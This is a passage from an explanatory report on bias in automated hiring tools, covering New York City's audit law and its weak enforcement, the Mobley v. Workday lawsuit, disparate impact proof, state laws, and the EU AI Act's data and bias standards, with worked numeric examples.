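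The required audits do not cover age or disability. A tool could reject everyone over 50 and still have perfect impact ratios if it did so equally across sexes and races. Gerchick and colleagues cite a study of comments on the draft rules, which found that industry lobbying helped keep the law's scope narrow, leaving out disability, pregnancy and age.

### Arguments for the law

Despite these gaps, errors in labeling who deserved the job can't distort selection rates or paired-résumé tests, because neither uses such a label.

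The audits are also meant to use real applicants. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* values the law for making employers account for how their systems behave towards the actual population of job seekers. If more women than men in the pool had taken career breaks, the selection rates would therefore reflect a penalty for those breaks, unlike the results of a paired-résumé test. The rates wouldn't identify the cause, however.

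Even the lack of a pass mark is defensible. With groups of 20, a strict limit of 0.8 would ban many fair tools by chance. It would also give employers a stronger reason to choose the time period or data that put them above it. Publishing the figure without a limit still lets applicants, lawyers and researchers see it and ask about it.

Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. An earlier study, *Null Compliance* (2024), found that 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8. The two results are compatible because each audit contains many ratios. If 4% of ratios fall below 0.8 independently of each other, 56% of audits with 20 ratios will have at least one. Because the audits compare so many small groups, a single low ratio is poor evidence against a tool, and the 53% shouldn't be read as the share of tools that discriminate.

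### Compliance and enforcement

Few employers have published audits or notices to applicants. Investigators for *Null Compliance*, a study by Wright and colleagues, searched the websites of 391 employers and found 13 distinct audit reports and 13 notices. Gerchick's team later found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. An industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, though such software doesn't always score or rank applicants.

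We can't tell from these numbers how many employers broke the law. An employer that hasn't posted an audit may be violating it, may not use an automated tool, or may have decided that its tool carries too little weight in hiring decisions for the law to apply. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", since an outsider can't tell these cases apart.

Employers who do publish audits often leave out required information. Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date of first use in 86% of the audits. In 54%, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate as the rule requires. They found 25 audit reports from 2023 but could find a 2024 successor for only 13, although the law requires a new audit every year that the tool remains in use. Some employers overwrote the previous audit by posting the new one at the same web address.

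The Department at first did little to correct this. In June 2025 its then commissioner told the City Council that it had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to enforce the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She said it was taking an "education-first approach" and had received few complaints. The low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because the Department asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, which an applicant who never got a notice is unlikely to know.

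DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 report in which the New York State Comptroller called the Department's enforcement "ineffective". The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025. Auditors made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the Department. The Department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. The Department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when it judged possible violations.

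The Department accepted most of the recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff and adopt written procedures. It also promised to question employers and watch demonstrations of their tools where appropriate.

A new commissioner, Samuel Levine, has since taken a stricter approach. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the agency has gained money, staff and a research and analytics division, and that Levine's early priorities include algorithmic decisions, pricing and subscriptions. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). The Council has also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, under the City of New York's *Local Law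 25 of 2026* (2026).

With more analysts, the Department should be able to catch faulty audits easily, because the documents are public and the arithmetic is simple. Employers who have posted nothing are harder to check. To establish that one of them needed an audit, the Department has to learn what software the employer uses and how much weight its recruiters give the score, and only the employer has that information.

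## The discrimination case against Workday

Applicants who think a hiring tool treated them unfairly can sue even if no one has audited the tool. The most prominent American case is *Mobley v. Workday*, which Derek Mobley filed in a federal court in California in 2023. Workday sells recruitment software to more than 11,500 organisations. The court has decided which claims may go ahead, but it has not found that any Workday tool discriminates.

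### The plaintiffs and the products

Mobley is a Black man, born in 1974, who has anxiety and depression. His lawyers Winston and Cooks' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday since 2017 and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Three more named plaintiffs have since joined him, and the suit now alleges discrimination based on race, sex, age and disability.

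The dispute centres on three features. Candidate Skills Match compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and rates the match from "strong" to "low". Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch suggests past applicants to recruiters. Spotlight and Fetch came from HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024. The 2024 complaint also objected to personality tests and to a connector for pymetrics, the maker of the screening games described earlier. Workday says the connector only links employers to other companies' tools.

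The complaint makes two main allegations about training data. One is that Workday's tools learn which candidates each employer seems to want, so they recommend fewer people from any group the employer disfavours. The other is that some of the algorithms learn only from a company's current staff and so favour people who resemble them. Both are plausible ways for bias to arise, but the complaint offers little direct evidence that they happened at Workday. It makes the first allegation "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for claims their client can't confirm first-hand. For support it relies on general research and on Amazon's résumé ranker. (It describes Amazon's applicants as white men, although the Reuters article said only that most were men.)

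Workday denies the claims. In a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), the company said that its technology considers only job qualifications and does not make hiring decisions. Even if that is true, the effects could still be unequal, because qualifications can be proxies for traits such as age. A graduation year, for example, reveals roughly how old someone is.

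### Rulings from 2024 to 2026

Workday first argued that discrimination law covers employers and not their software suppliers. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). She held that a supplier can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer delegates a traditional hiring function to it, such as rejecting applicants. A spreadsheet company, by contrast, would not be liable if an employer used its program to filter out everyone over 40, because the spreadsheet takes no part in the decision.

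Lin let the disparate impact claims proceed and dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because the complaint gave no facts suggesting intent. At this stage, judges assume that the alleged facts are true. Lin cited the alleged bias in the training data as one reason to let the case continue, but nobody had yet examined that data.

She also gave weight to Mobley's unbroken run of rejections. The complaint projected 266 million applications and 24 million job offers on Workday's platform in 2023, or about one offer for every 11 applications. If each application independently had that chance of success, about one applicant in 13,000 would get 100 straight rejections. If the chance was only 2% per application, about one in eight would. The run is therefore a reason to investigate, but it can't show how much the software contributed, as opposed to strong competition or a recruiter's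 judgement.

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which people must opt in to join. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday's platform from 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application without recommending them, and the software must have either passed that result to the employer or rejected the application automatically. Members need not show that they were qualified for the jobs, because the alleged injury is having to compete on unequal terms.

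Preliminary certification only lets the plaintiffs notify possible members, and Lin did not weigh the evidence before granting it. Workday warned that the group could include hundreds of millions of people, since employers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in that period. More than 15,000 people joined.

In March 2026, Lin confirmed that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, HR Dive reported. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that only employees can. In July, she refused to let Workday appeal this point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A later appeal could still end the federal age claim without any court deciding whether the software is biased.

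The June 2026 ruling concerned claims the new plaintiffs added. Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* summarises it from Duane Morris, a law firm that advises employers. Lin held that California's discrimination law can apply to applicants in other states because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. She also let Jill Hughes argue that the tools screen out ill people through proxies such as medical leave. She dismissed a claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it.

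On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective and to refuse a wider class action that could include millions of people. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the two filings. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000 people who joined. It also says that two different companies built the three features using different training data, and that each employer chooses whether and how to use them. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members will have to pursue their age claims individually.

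### How disparate impact is proved

Under Title VII, a disparate impact case has up to three steps, and each needs different evidence.

| What must be shown | By whom | Evidence needed for a screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| A specific practice causes a significant gap between groups | Applicants | Scores, decisions and group membership for many applicants |
| The practice is related to the job and necessary for the business | Employer | Records linking scores to job performance |
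| An alternative would serve the employer's needs with a smaller gap, and the employer refuses to adopt it | Applicants | Training data, or a way to test other versions of the tool |

The first step requires a gap in outcomes that the tool caused. Suppose employers that switch on a feature advance 20% of younger applicants and 12% of older ones, while employers that leave it off advance 20% and 18%. The gap is 8 points with the feature and 2 points without it, so the feature may account for 6 of the 8 points, provided the employers and their applicants are otherwise alike.

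The plaintiffs don't seem to have data for such a comparison. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' statements describe the same rejections and unanswered applications at the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This weakens any inference from the rejections alone, but it doesn't show that the features are neutral, because it leaves out how younger applicants fared at the same employers. Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on what caused the rejections and did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include it.

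Graduation years could indicate applicants' ages, as Lin suggested in 2025. But some applicants, including some of the plaintiffs, leave these dates out, so the estimate would miss people who hid their age because they expected discrimination.

### Why the plaintiffs lack the evidence

Each side in a lawsuit can normally demand relevant records from the other, but in May 2026 a magistrate judge refused the plaintiffs two of the most useful kinds of records, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

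The plaintiffs had asked for the applicant records of Workday's customers. Workday stores these records, but CDF Labor Law (2026) notes that the customers own them under their contracts with Workday. The contracts allow Workday to hand over the records under a court order, but the judge held that this did not give Workday enough legal control over them to be required to produce them. Some of the employers the plaintiffs approached had told them to ask Workday. The judge encouraged everyone to work out a solution.

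The plaintiffs also asked for the data from Workday's own bias tests. The judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects it, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday had told the public that it tests for bias, but the judge held that mentioning the tests did not waive the privilege. A company can therefore advertise its testing and keep the results from people who sue it. (PYMNTS, summarising another law firm's article, reports that Workday did have to produce the historical data underlying its tests. The accounts are compatible only if this means records from before the lawyers made their selection.)

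The plaintiffs won access to Workday's reports to the government on its own workforce. These could show whom Workday employs while using its own tools, but not how the tools scored applicants to thousands of other companies.

The plaintiffs' lawyers may be to blame for some of the missing evidence. According to Law360, Lin said in January 2026 that there were signs they had been "asleep at the wheel".

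### Justifying the tool

If the applicants prove that a tool causes a gap, the employer can still win by showing that the tool measures something the job requires. The most direct evidence is that high scorers perform better than low scorers. But a firm that hires only high scorers can't tell how low scorers would have done, which is the problem of selective labels. Showing that the tool accurately predicts past hiring decisions would not be enough, because those decisions may not have identified good workers.

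The federal age law gives employers an easier defence. They need to show only that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and they can win even if a less discriminatory alternative existed. Whether such an alternative existed therefore matters for the race and sex claims against Workday, but not for the federal age claim that 15,000 people have joined.

### Equally accurate models with different gaps

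One dataset can yield many models that are equally accurate but treat groups differently. Researchers call this model multiplicity. Training reduces the number of errors regardless of whom they affect. When features contain similar information, as a degree and a first job often do, many combinations of weights produce about the same number of errors. The resulting model may depend on minor choices, such as the random starting weights or which of two similar features the developer keeps.

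Suppose a firm tests two models on 100 men and 100 women whose job performance it knows. Half of each group performed well.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Men recommended | 60 | 50 |
| Women recommended | 40 | 50 |
| Recommended people who performed well | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Correct predictions | 160 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Impact ratio for women | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Model A wrongly recommends 15 men and 5 women, and it fails to recommend 5 qualified men and 15 qualified women. Model B makes 10 errors of each kind in each group. The firm could replace A with B without losing accuracy, so a court could reasonably regard B as a less discriminatory alternative.

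Making an algorithm fairer can make it perform worse, but doesn't always. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull's adjusted bail algorithm was both fairer and more accurate than the original. In *Hiring as Exploration*, the exploring algorithm chose a more racially diverse group of applicants than the standard one did, but the firm would probably have hired slightly fewer of the applicants it chose. A court would have to decide whether such an alternative still serves the employer's needs.

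The comparison also depends on the test data. If a developer tries hundreds of models on the same 200 people and keeps the one with the smallest gap, that gap is probably small partly by luck, so the developer needs to check the result on new applicants. Biased labels in the test data can make an equally useful alternative look less accurate.

Employers may worry that choosing a model for its effect on racial groups is itself discrimination. In 2009 the US Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded the results of a promotion exam because too few Black and Hispanic candidates had passed. The Court also said that, before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it to be fair to people of every race. Comparing models before using any of them looks more like designing a test than discarding its results, though the case did not involve software.

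The vendor is best placed to find a better model because it can train and compare many versions, but applicants bear the burden of identifying one, usually without access to the training data.

### Federal policy since April 2025

The EEOC supported Mobley in 2024. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the agency relied on guidance about AI and adverse impact that it later deleted. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to deprioritize disparate impact enforcement.

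The order binds agencies, but it cannot repeal the disparate impact provision that Congress added to Title VII in 1991. The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion against the 1978 hiring guidelines does not bind the courts. Private plaintiffs can still sue under Title VII after filing a charge with the EEOC and receiving a right-to-sue notice. Mobley filed his charge in June 2021 and got his notice in November 2022. But applicants lose an agency that could investigate on their behalf and demand an employer's records before a lawsuit begins.

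### State laws

State laws now matter more, and they differ. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on protected groups, whatever the intent. It also bans using postcodes as a proxy for those groups and requires employers to tell people when they use AI in employment decisions.

California's rules, in force since 1 October 2025, apply its existing discrimination law to automated systems. Courts may consider whether an employer tested for bias, how good the tests were and how it responded to the results. Employers must keep relevant records for four years, including data used to customise a tool for them. The Workday plaintiffs have struggled to get records like these, but requiring employers to keep them doesn't by itself give applicants access.

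According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), Connecticut law has barred employers since 1 October 2026 from using an automated tool as a defence to a discrimination claim. The state's human rights commission may consider bias testing, but testing does not guarantee protection. Duties to explain a tool's purpose and the data it uses begin in October 2027.

Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The legislature postponed the act from February to June 2026 and then replaced it with SB 26-189, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, before the original duties took effect. Mills presents reasonable care as the current standard and says the first act took effect in February 2026. The date is wrong, and the description of the standard is not a reliable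 guide to what Colorado requires now, because reasonable care was the central duty of the replaced act.

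## The EU AI Act's data rules and the technical standards on bias

The American laws described so far mostly deal with a tool's effects on applicants. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in 2024, also regulates the data. Article 10 requires companies that develop high-risk systems to examine their training and test data for bias. This requirement does not apply until December 2027, and the technical standards meant to explain how to fulfil it are unfinished.

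### High-risk systems and banned predictions

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. In employment, it covers systems that target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates, and systems used for promotion, dismissal or monitoring staff. In criminal justice, it covers tools that police or prison authorities use to assess a person's risk of offending or reoffending, evaluate evidence or profile suspects. It also covers tools that help judges research the facts and apply the law. A company may argue that a listed system is not high-risk because it does only a narrow task and poses no significant risk. This exception does not apply if the system profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate or predict something about them, as a résumé ranker does.

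Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. A score based on nationality, debts and type of car would be illegal. A European version of PATTERN, which counts convictions and misconduct in prison, would probably be high-risk but legal. The word "solely" leaves room for argument about whether a few facts from a criminal record would take a system outside the ban.

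Both rules concern predictions about people. A forecast of where crimes will happen, like PredPol's, appears to fall outside both the ban and the high-risk list. If so, Article 10 doesn't apply to the kind of system Lum and Isaac were studying when they found large distortions in the Oakland drug records.

The high-risk duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the missing standards as one reason for the delay.

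### What Article 10 requires

The duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. An organisation that uses the system is a deployer. An employer that builds and uses its own résumé ranker is both a provider and a deployer.

Article 10 covers three kinds of data: training data, validation data for choosing between versions of a model, and test data for measuring the final one. Davenport (2025), in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, sets out the article's text. (Davenport leads the working group that is drafting the European standards on bias and datasets.) The provider must have practices for managing the data that cover

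- design choices
- how the data was collected, where it came from and, for personal data, its original purpose
- labelling, cleaning and other preparation
- assumptions about what the data is supposed to measure
- whether enough suitable data is available
- possible biases that could endanger people, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination
- measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases
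- gaps in the data and how to fill them.

The duty to state assumptions is useful because a provider that trains on "hired" or "rearrested" must write down what that label stands for. Structural bias arises in the gap between what a label is meant to measure and what the data record. The text on bias also emphasizes cases "where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". This covers the feedback loop in predictive policing and hiring tools that retrain on the people they helped to select.

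The datasets must suit the system's purpose and be "sufficiently representative", with as few errors and omissions as possible. They must have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the system is meant to be used, and take account of the place and setting of use. A model trained on applications in Madrid may therefore need other data before an employer in Warsaw can use it. The article contains no metric or number, and the Act does not define bias.

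### Using sensitive data to look for bias

A provider can't check a dataset for ethnic bias without knowing people's ethnicity, which EU data protection law generally forbids organisations from processing. The same protection covers religion, health, sexual orientation, political opinions and trade union membership. It doesn't cover sex or age, so a provider can usually test for bias by sex or age under the ordinary data protection rules.

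The Act makes an exception for finding and correcting bias. Until 2026 this was in Article 10(5) and applied only to providers of high-risk systems. The current text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, keeps the requirement that the processing be "strictly necessary" and sets six conditions:

1. No other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would do the job.
2. The provider limits reuse of the sensitive data and protects it with measures such as replacing names with codes.
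3. Only authorised people have access, under strict controls and with a record of who used it.
4. No other party receives the data or gets access to it.
5. The provider deletes it once the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. The provider records why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

Two of these conditions make auditing harder. If no other party may see the ethnicity column, an outside auditor, which New York's law requires, probably cannot check the provider's figures. Once the provider deletes the column, nobody can repeat the test on a new version of the model unless applicants supply the information again.

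The amendments extended the exception to deployers, and to providers of systems that are not high-risk, under the same conditions. This is probably the more useful change for hiring, since employers often hold applicant records that their software vendors can't use freely, as the Workday case showed. But under Article 4a the extension creates no obligation to look for bias, so employers can choose not to collect the data needed to check for it.

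The EU's data protection authorities were wary of the change and recommended in January 2026 that such processing remain strictly necessary and clearly limited. The final text keeps the word "strictly". The *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by the digital rights network EDRi still lists the rules on sensitive data among the safeguards that the amendments weaken or complicate.

Providers will have to interpret the conditions themselves. Davenport explained in 2025 that the standards did not cover the conditions because they are a permission, not a requirement, and because the committee did not know how to standardise phrases such as "strictly necessary".

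### What the standards ask an assessor to do

The Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request. Following a standard is voluntary. But if the Commission finds that a standard reflects the law and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it complies with the corresponding duty. CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's deadlines of April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had one such standard, on quality management, and none on bias or data.

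In the meantime, an assessor can use guidance from the US standards agency NIST, two documents from the international bodies ISO and IEC, a standard from the engineers' association IEEE, and the European drafts.

| Document | Main content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 1270 | Three categories of bias and where to look for them | Voluntary US guidance, published in 2022 |
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Sources of bias and ways to measure it | Technical report from 2021, adopted in Europe in 2023 |
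| ISO/IEC TS 12791 | Techniques for reducing bias | Technical specification, published and adopted in Europe in 2024 |
| IEEE 7003-2024 | A process for handling bias, recorded in a "bias profile" | Voluntary standard |
| prEN 18283 | Requirements for assessing and treating bias | European draft, open for public comment since October 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Requirements for creating, measuring and managing datasets | European draft, still in development |

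NIST SP 1270 is the broadest and divides bias into systemic, statistical and human categories. Systemic bias comes from how institutions work, for instance when a firm recruits mainly through referrals from its existing staff. Statistical bias comes from unrepresentative samples and errors in processing. Human bias comes from mistakes in people's judgement, such as when a manager's first impression affects how they see the whole interview. NIST mainly argues that developers concentrate on statistical bias and neglect the other two. An assessor can use the categories to decide where to look, but they don't include a test for whether a particular gap is bias.

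ISO/IEC TR 24027 deals more directly with measurement. It covers every stage of a system's life, and its metrics include differences in selection rates and error rates between groups. ISO/IEC TS 12791 covers mitigation after an assessor has found a problem, with techniques for organisations of any type and size, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024). *Policy Review*'s article *Standardised bias?* stresses that TS 12791 is a technical specification and not a standard. Neither ISO/IEC document gives a company the presumption of compliance.

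IEEE 7003-2024 is mostly about process. The developer identifies who could be affected, examines how the data represents them, assesses the risks, keeps watching for changes after release and records all this in the bias profile. (Despite the name, it is not a set of measurements like Ceccon and colleagues' Data Bias Profile.)

The European draft on bias also requires a bias profile and is stricter about what goes into it, according to *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* (Napolitano, 2026). Providers start from the grounds of discrimination in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which include sex, race, disability and age, and identify the groups at risk. For each risk, they choose a metric, justify it and set the amount of error they will tolerate before they test. The provider has to show that the system is acceptable, so a lack of evidence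 counts against it. The draft requires tests of the data and of the system's output but only recommends tests of real-world outcomes.

The companion draft, prEN 18284, defines ways to measure whether a dataset is representative, relevant, complete and correct, according to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). Davenport's June 2025 outline had separate parts for raw data and for annotations, the labels that people add. This division is sensible because missing people and wrong labels had different effects on Ceccon and colleagues' models. For the other draft, the outline had the note "help welcomed" under "measures of bias".

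If the bias standard moves at the same pace as the quality management standard, it would be ready only weeks before the duties apply. The quality management draft went out for comment in late 2025, failed to win enough support from national members and drew 1,288 comments. The Official Journal cited the finished standard on 14 October 2026, about a year after the consultation began.

### Documenting a dataset

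Many of Article 10's requirements resemble the questions in *Datasheets for Datasets*, a proposal that Gebru and colleagues first circulated in 2018. Manufacturers supply electronic components with datasheets that describe how each part behaves and when it is safe to use. The paper proposes similar datasheets for data, covering each dataset's purpose and contents, how its creators collected, cleaned and labelled it, what it is suitable for, and who distributes and maintains it. The Act adopts the term in Annex IV, which requires a high-risk system's technical documentation to include, where relevant, datasheets describing the origin, selection, labelling and cleaning of the training data.

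A datasheet can prevent some of the misuse seen in earlier cases. A datasheet for the Broward County file would have stated that the file contains COMPAS's output, not its training data. But a datasheet records what its author believes, so someone still has to compare it with the data. ProPublica's description of its two-year data, for example, did not match the file.

### The requirements applied to one file

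Suppose an insurer in Antwerp wants to rank applicants for jobs handling claims. It has 5,000 past applications, 3,000 from men and 2,000 from women. Its managers hired 600 of the men (20%) and 240 of the women (12%). An assessor working through Article 10 might record the following.

| Subject | Entry in the record | What the rules leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | "Hired" stands for "would do the job well". Twelve managers decided, and nobody knows how the 4,160 people not hired would have done | How good a stand-in the label must be |
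| Origin | Applications from 2018 to 2024, sent in to fill vacancies | How old the data may be |
| Preparation | Staff deleted 310 applications that people had withdrawn | Which deletions matter |
| Representativeness | Women are 40% of the file | The reference population |
| Possible bias | Hiring rates of 20% and 12%; the other columns reveal sex fairly well | The metric and the acceptable gap |
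| Gaps | No ethnicity; one branch's applications from 2021 are missing | When a gap makes the file unusable |
| Measures | Look for a second label, such as performance ratings | How much improvement is enough |

Whether a group is underrepresented can depend on the reference population. Suppose women make up 40% of the file. If they are also 40% of the firm's current applicants, 48% of the local workforce and 55% of people who handle insurance claims, the shortfall is 0, 8 or 15 percentage points. Article 10 refers to the people on whom the provider intends to use the system, which suggests comparing the file with the applicants and finding no shortfall. But the firm's advertising may have shaped that pool, so a file that matches the applicants can still leave out people who never saw the vacancy. Napolitano describes an investigation in France by the campaign group Global Witness, which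 found that Facebook showed advertisements for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and those for mechanics to women 6% of the time, although the advertisers had not targeted either sex.

For bias in the labels, the assessor could use any of the dataset metrics from Ceccon and colleagues' experiment. The difference in hiring rates is 8 percentage points, and the ratio is 0.6. A provider that tolerates a difference of up to 10 points would accept the file, while one that requires a ratio of at least 0.8 would reject it, and either could reasonably justify its decision. Setting the tolerance before the test should discourage a provider from choosing whichever standard the file meets, though a firm that has worked with its hiring records for years already has a good idea of what they contain.

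The next test concerns the system's output. Suppose the insurer holds back 1,000 applications and trains a model on the rest. Among the held-back applicants whom managers had hired, the model recommends 90 of the 120 men (75%) and 35 of the 48 women (73%), a gap of 2 points. With so few women, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −13 to +17 points. An ordinary significance test finds no significant difference, and the firm might take that as a pass. But if the firm has to show that the gap is below a tolerance of 10 points, it fails, because the data is compatible with a gap of 17. At the same rates, it would need about 3,500 test applications to pass. Putting the burden of proof on the firm in this way seems to be the best idea in the draft, although it will be expensive for small firms and for firms testing for bias against small groups.

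A larger test would still use the managers' decisions as its labels. The insurer could check those decisions by having several people regrade a few hundred old applications against written criteria for the job, with names and other signs of sex removed. Article 10's "appropriate measures" could include such a check, but its text doesn't require one.

### Flexible rules and whether anyone can check them

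There is a good case for leaving the metric open. The same article has to cover hiring, schools, credit and policing, and the proofs that followed the COMPAS dispute show that no tool can meet every fairness criterion when base rates differ. The draft standard acknowledges this. In Napolitano's example, 100 people apply from each of two groups, and 50 in the first and 20 in the second are qualified. Recommending 30 from each gives equal selection rates, but at least 10 of those from the second group are unqualified. Recommending 80% of the qualified people in each group, and no one else, means recommending 40 and 16, an impact ratio of 0.4. No standards committee can decide which of these approaches is right for every employer in Europe. A fixed threshold would also be unreliable for small groups, as New York's audits show, and providers would tune their systems to pass it.

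Critics object less to the flexibility than to the fact that providers are the ones who use it. Most providers of high-risk systems in Annex III assess themselves, with no outside audit. Only the provider and the authorities see the bias profile, so a rejected applicant can't find out which metric the provider chose or how large a gap it accepted. Napolitano points out that the Facebook case became known only because a campaign group investigated.

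The draft's scope gives providers further discretion. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's entry for prEN 18283, says that the draft covers bias "unwanted" by the provider and deployer according to their specification of the system. If the Antwerp insurer specifies a tool that predicts whom its managers would hire, a model that copies their preference for men meets that specification. The insurer would still have to comply with Article 10 and discrimination law, but a standard on bias should cover such cases itself.

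The drafting process has also drawn complaints. Current projects are confidential, and in November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission for more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). CEN and CENELEC have also shortened the procedure. If national members approve a draft at the comment stage, the two bodies can skip the final vote, in which case they will address the comments in the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). Objections to the bias draft's treatment of metrics may therefore change only its second edition. According to the law firm CMS, supporters reply that the public can still comment and that companies need something to follow.

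Compliance with vague duties can be partly checked. An inspector with the documents could verify that the insurer set its tolerance before the test, that its arithmetic is correct and that the missing branch appears in the record. The inspector couldn't judge whether 10 points was the right tolerance, because neither the Act nor the draft specifies one. New York City does the opposite, fixing the calculation and making employers publish the result without requiring anyone to examine the data. European providers could publish the metric, tolerance and result from each bias profile without revealing anyone's personal data, and applicants would then at least know what they were disputing.
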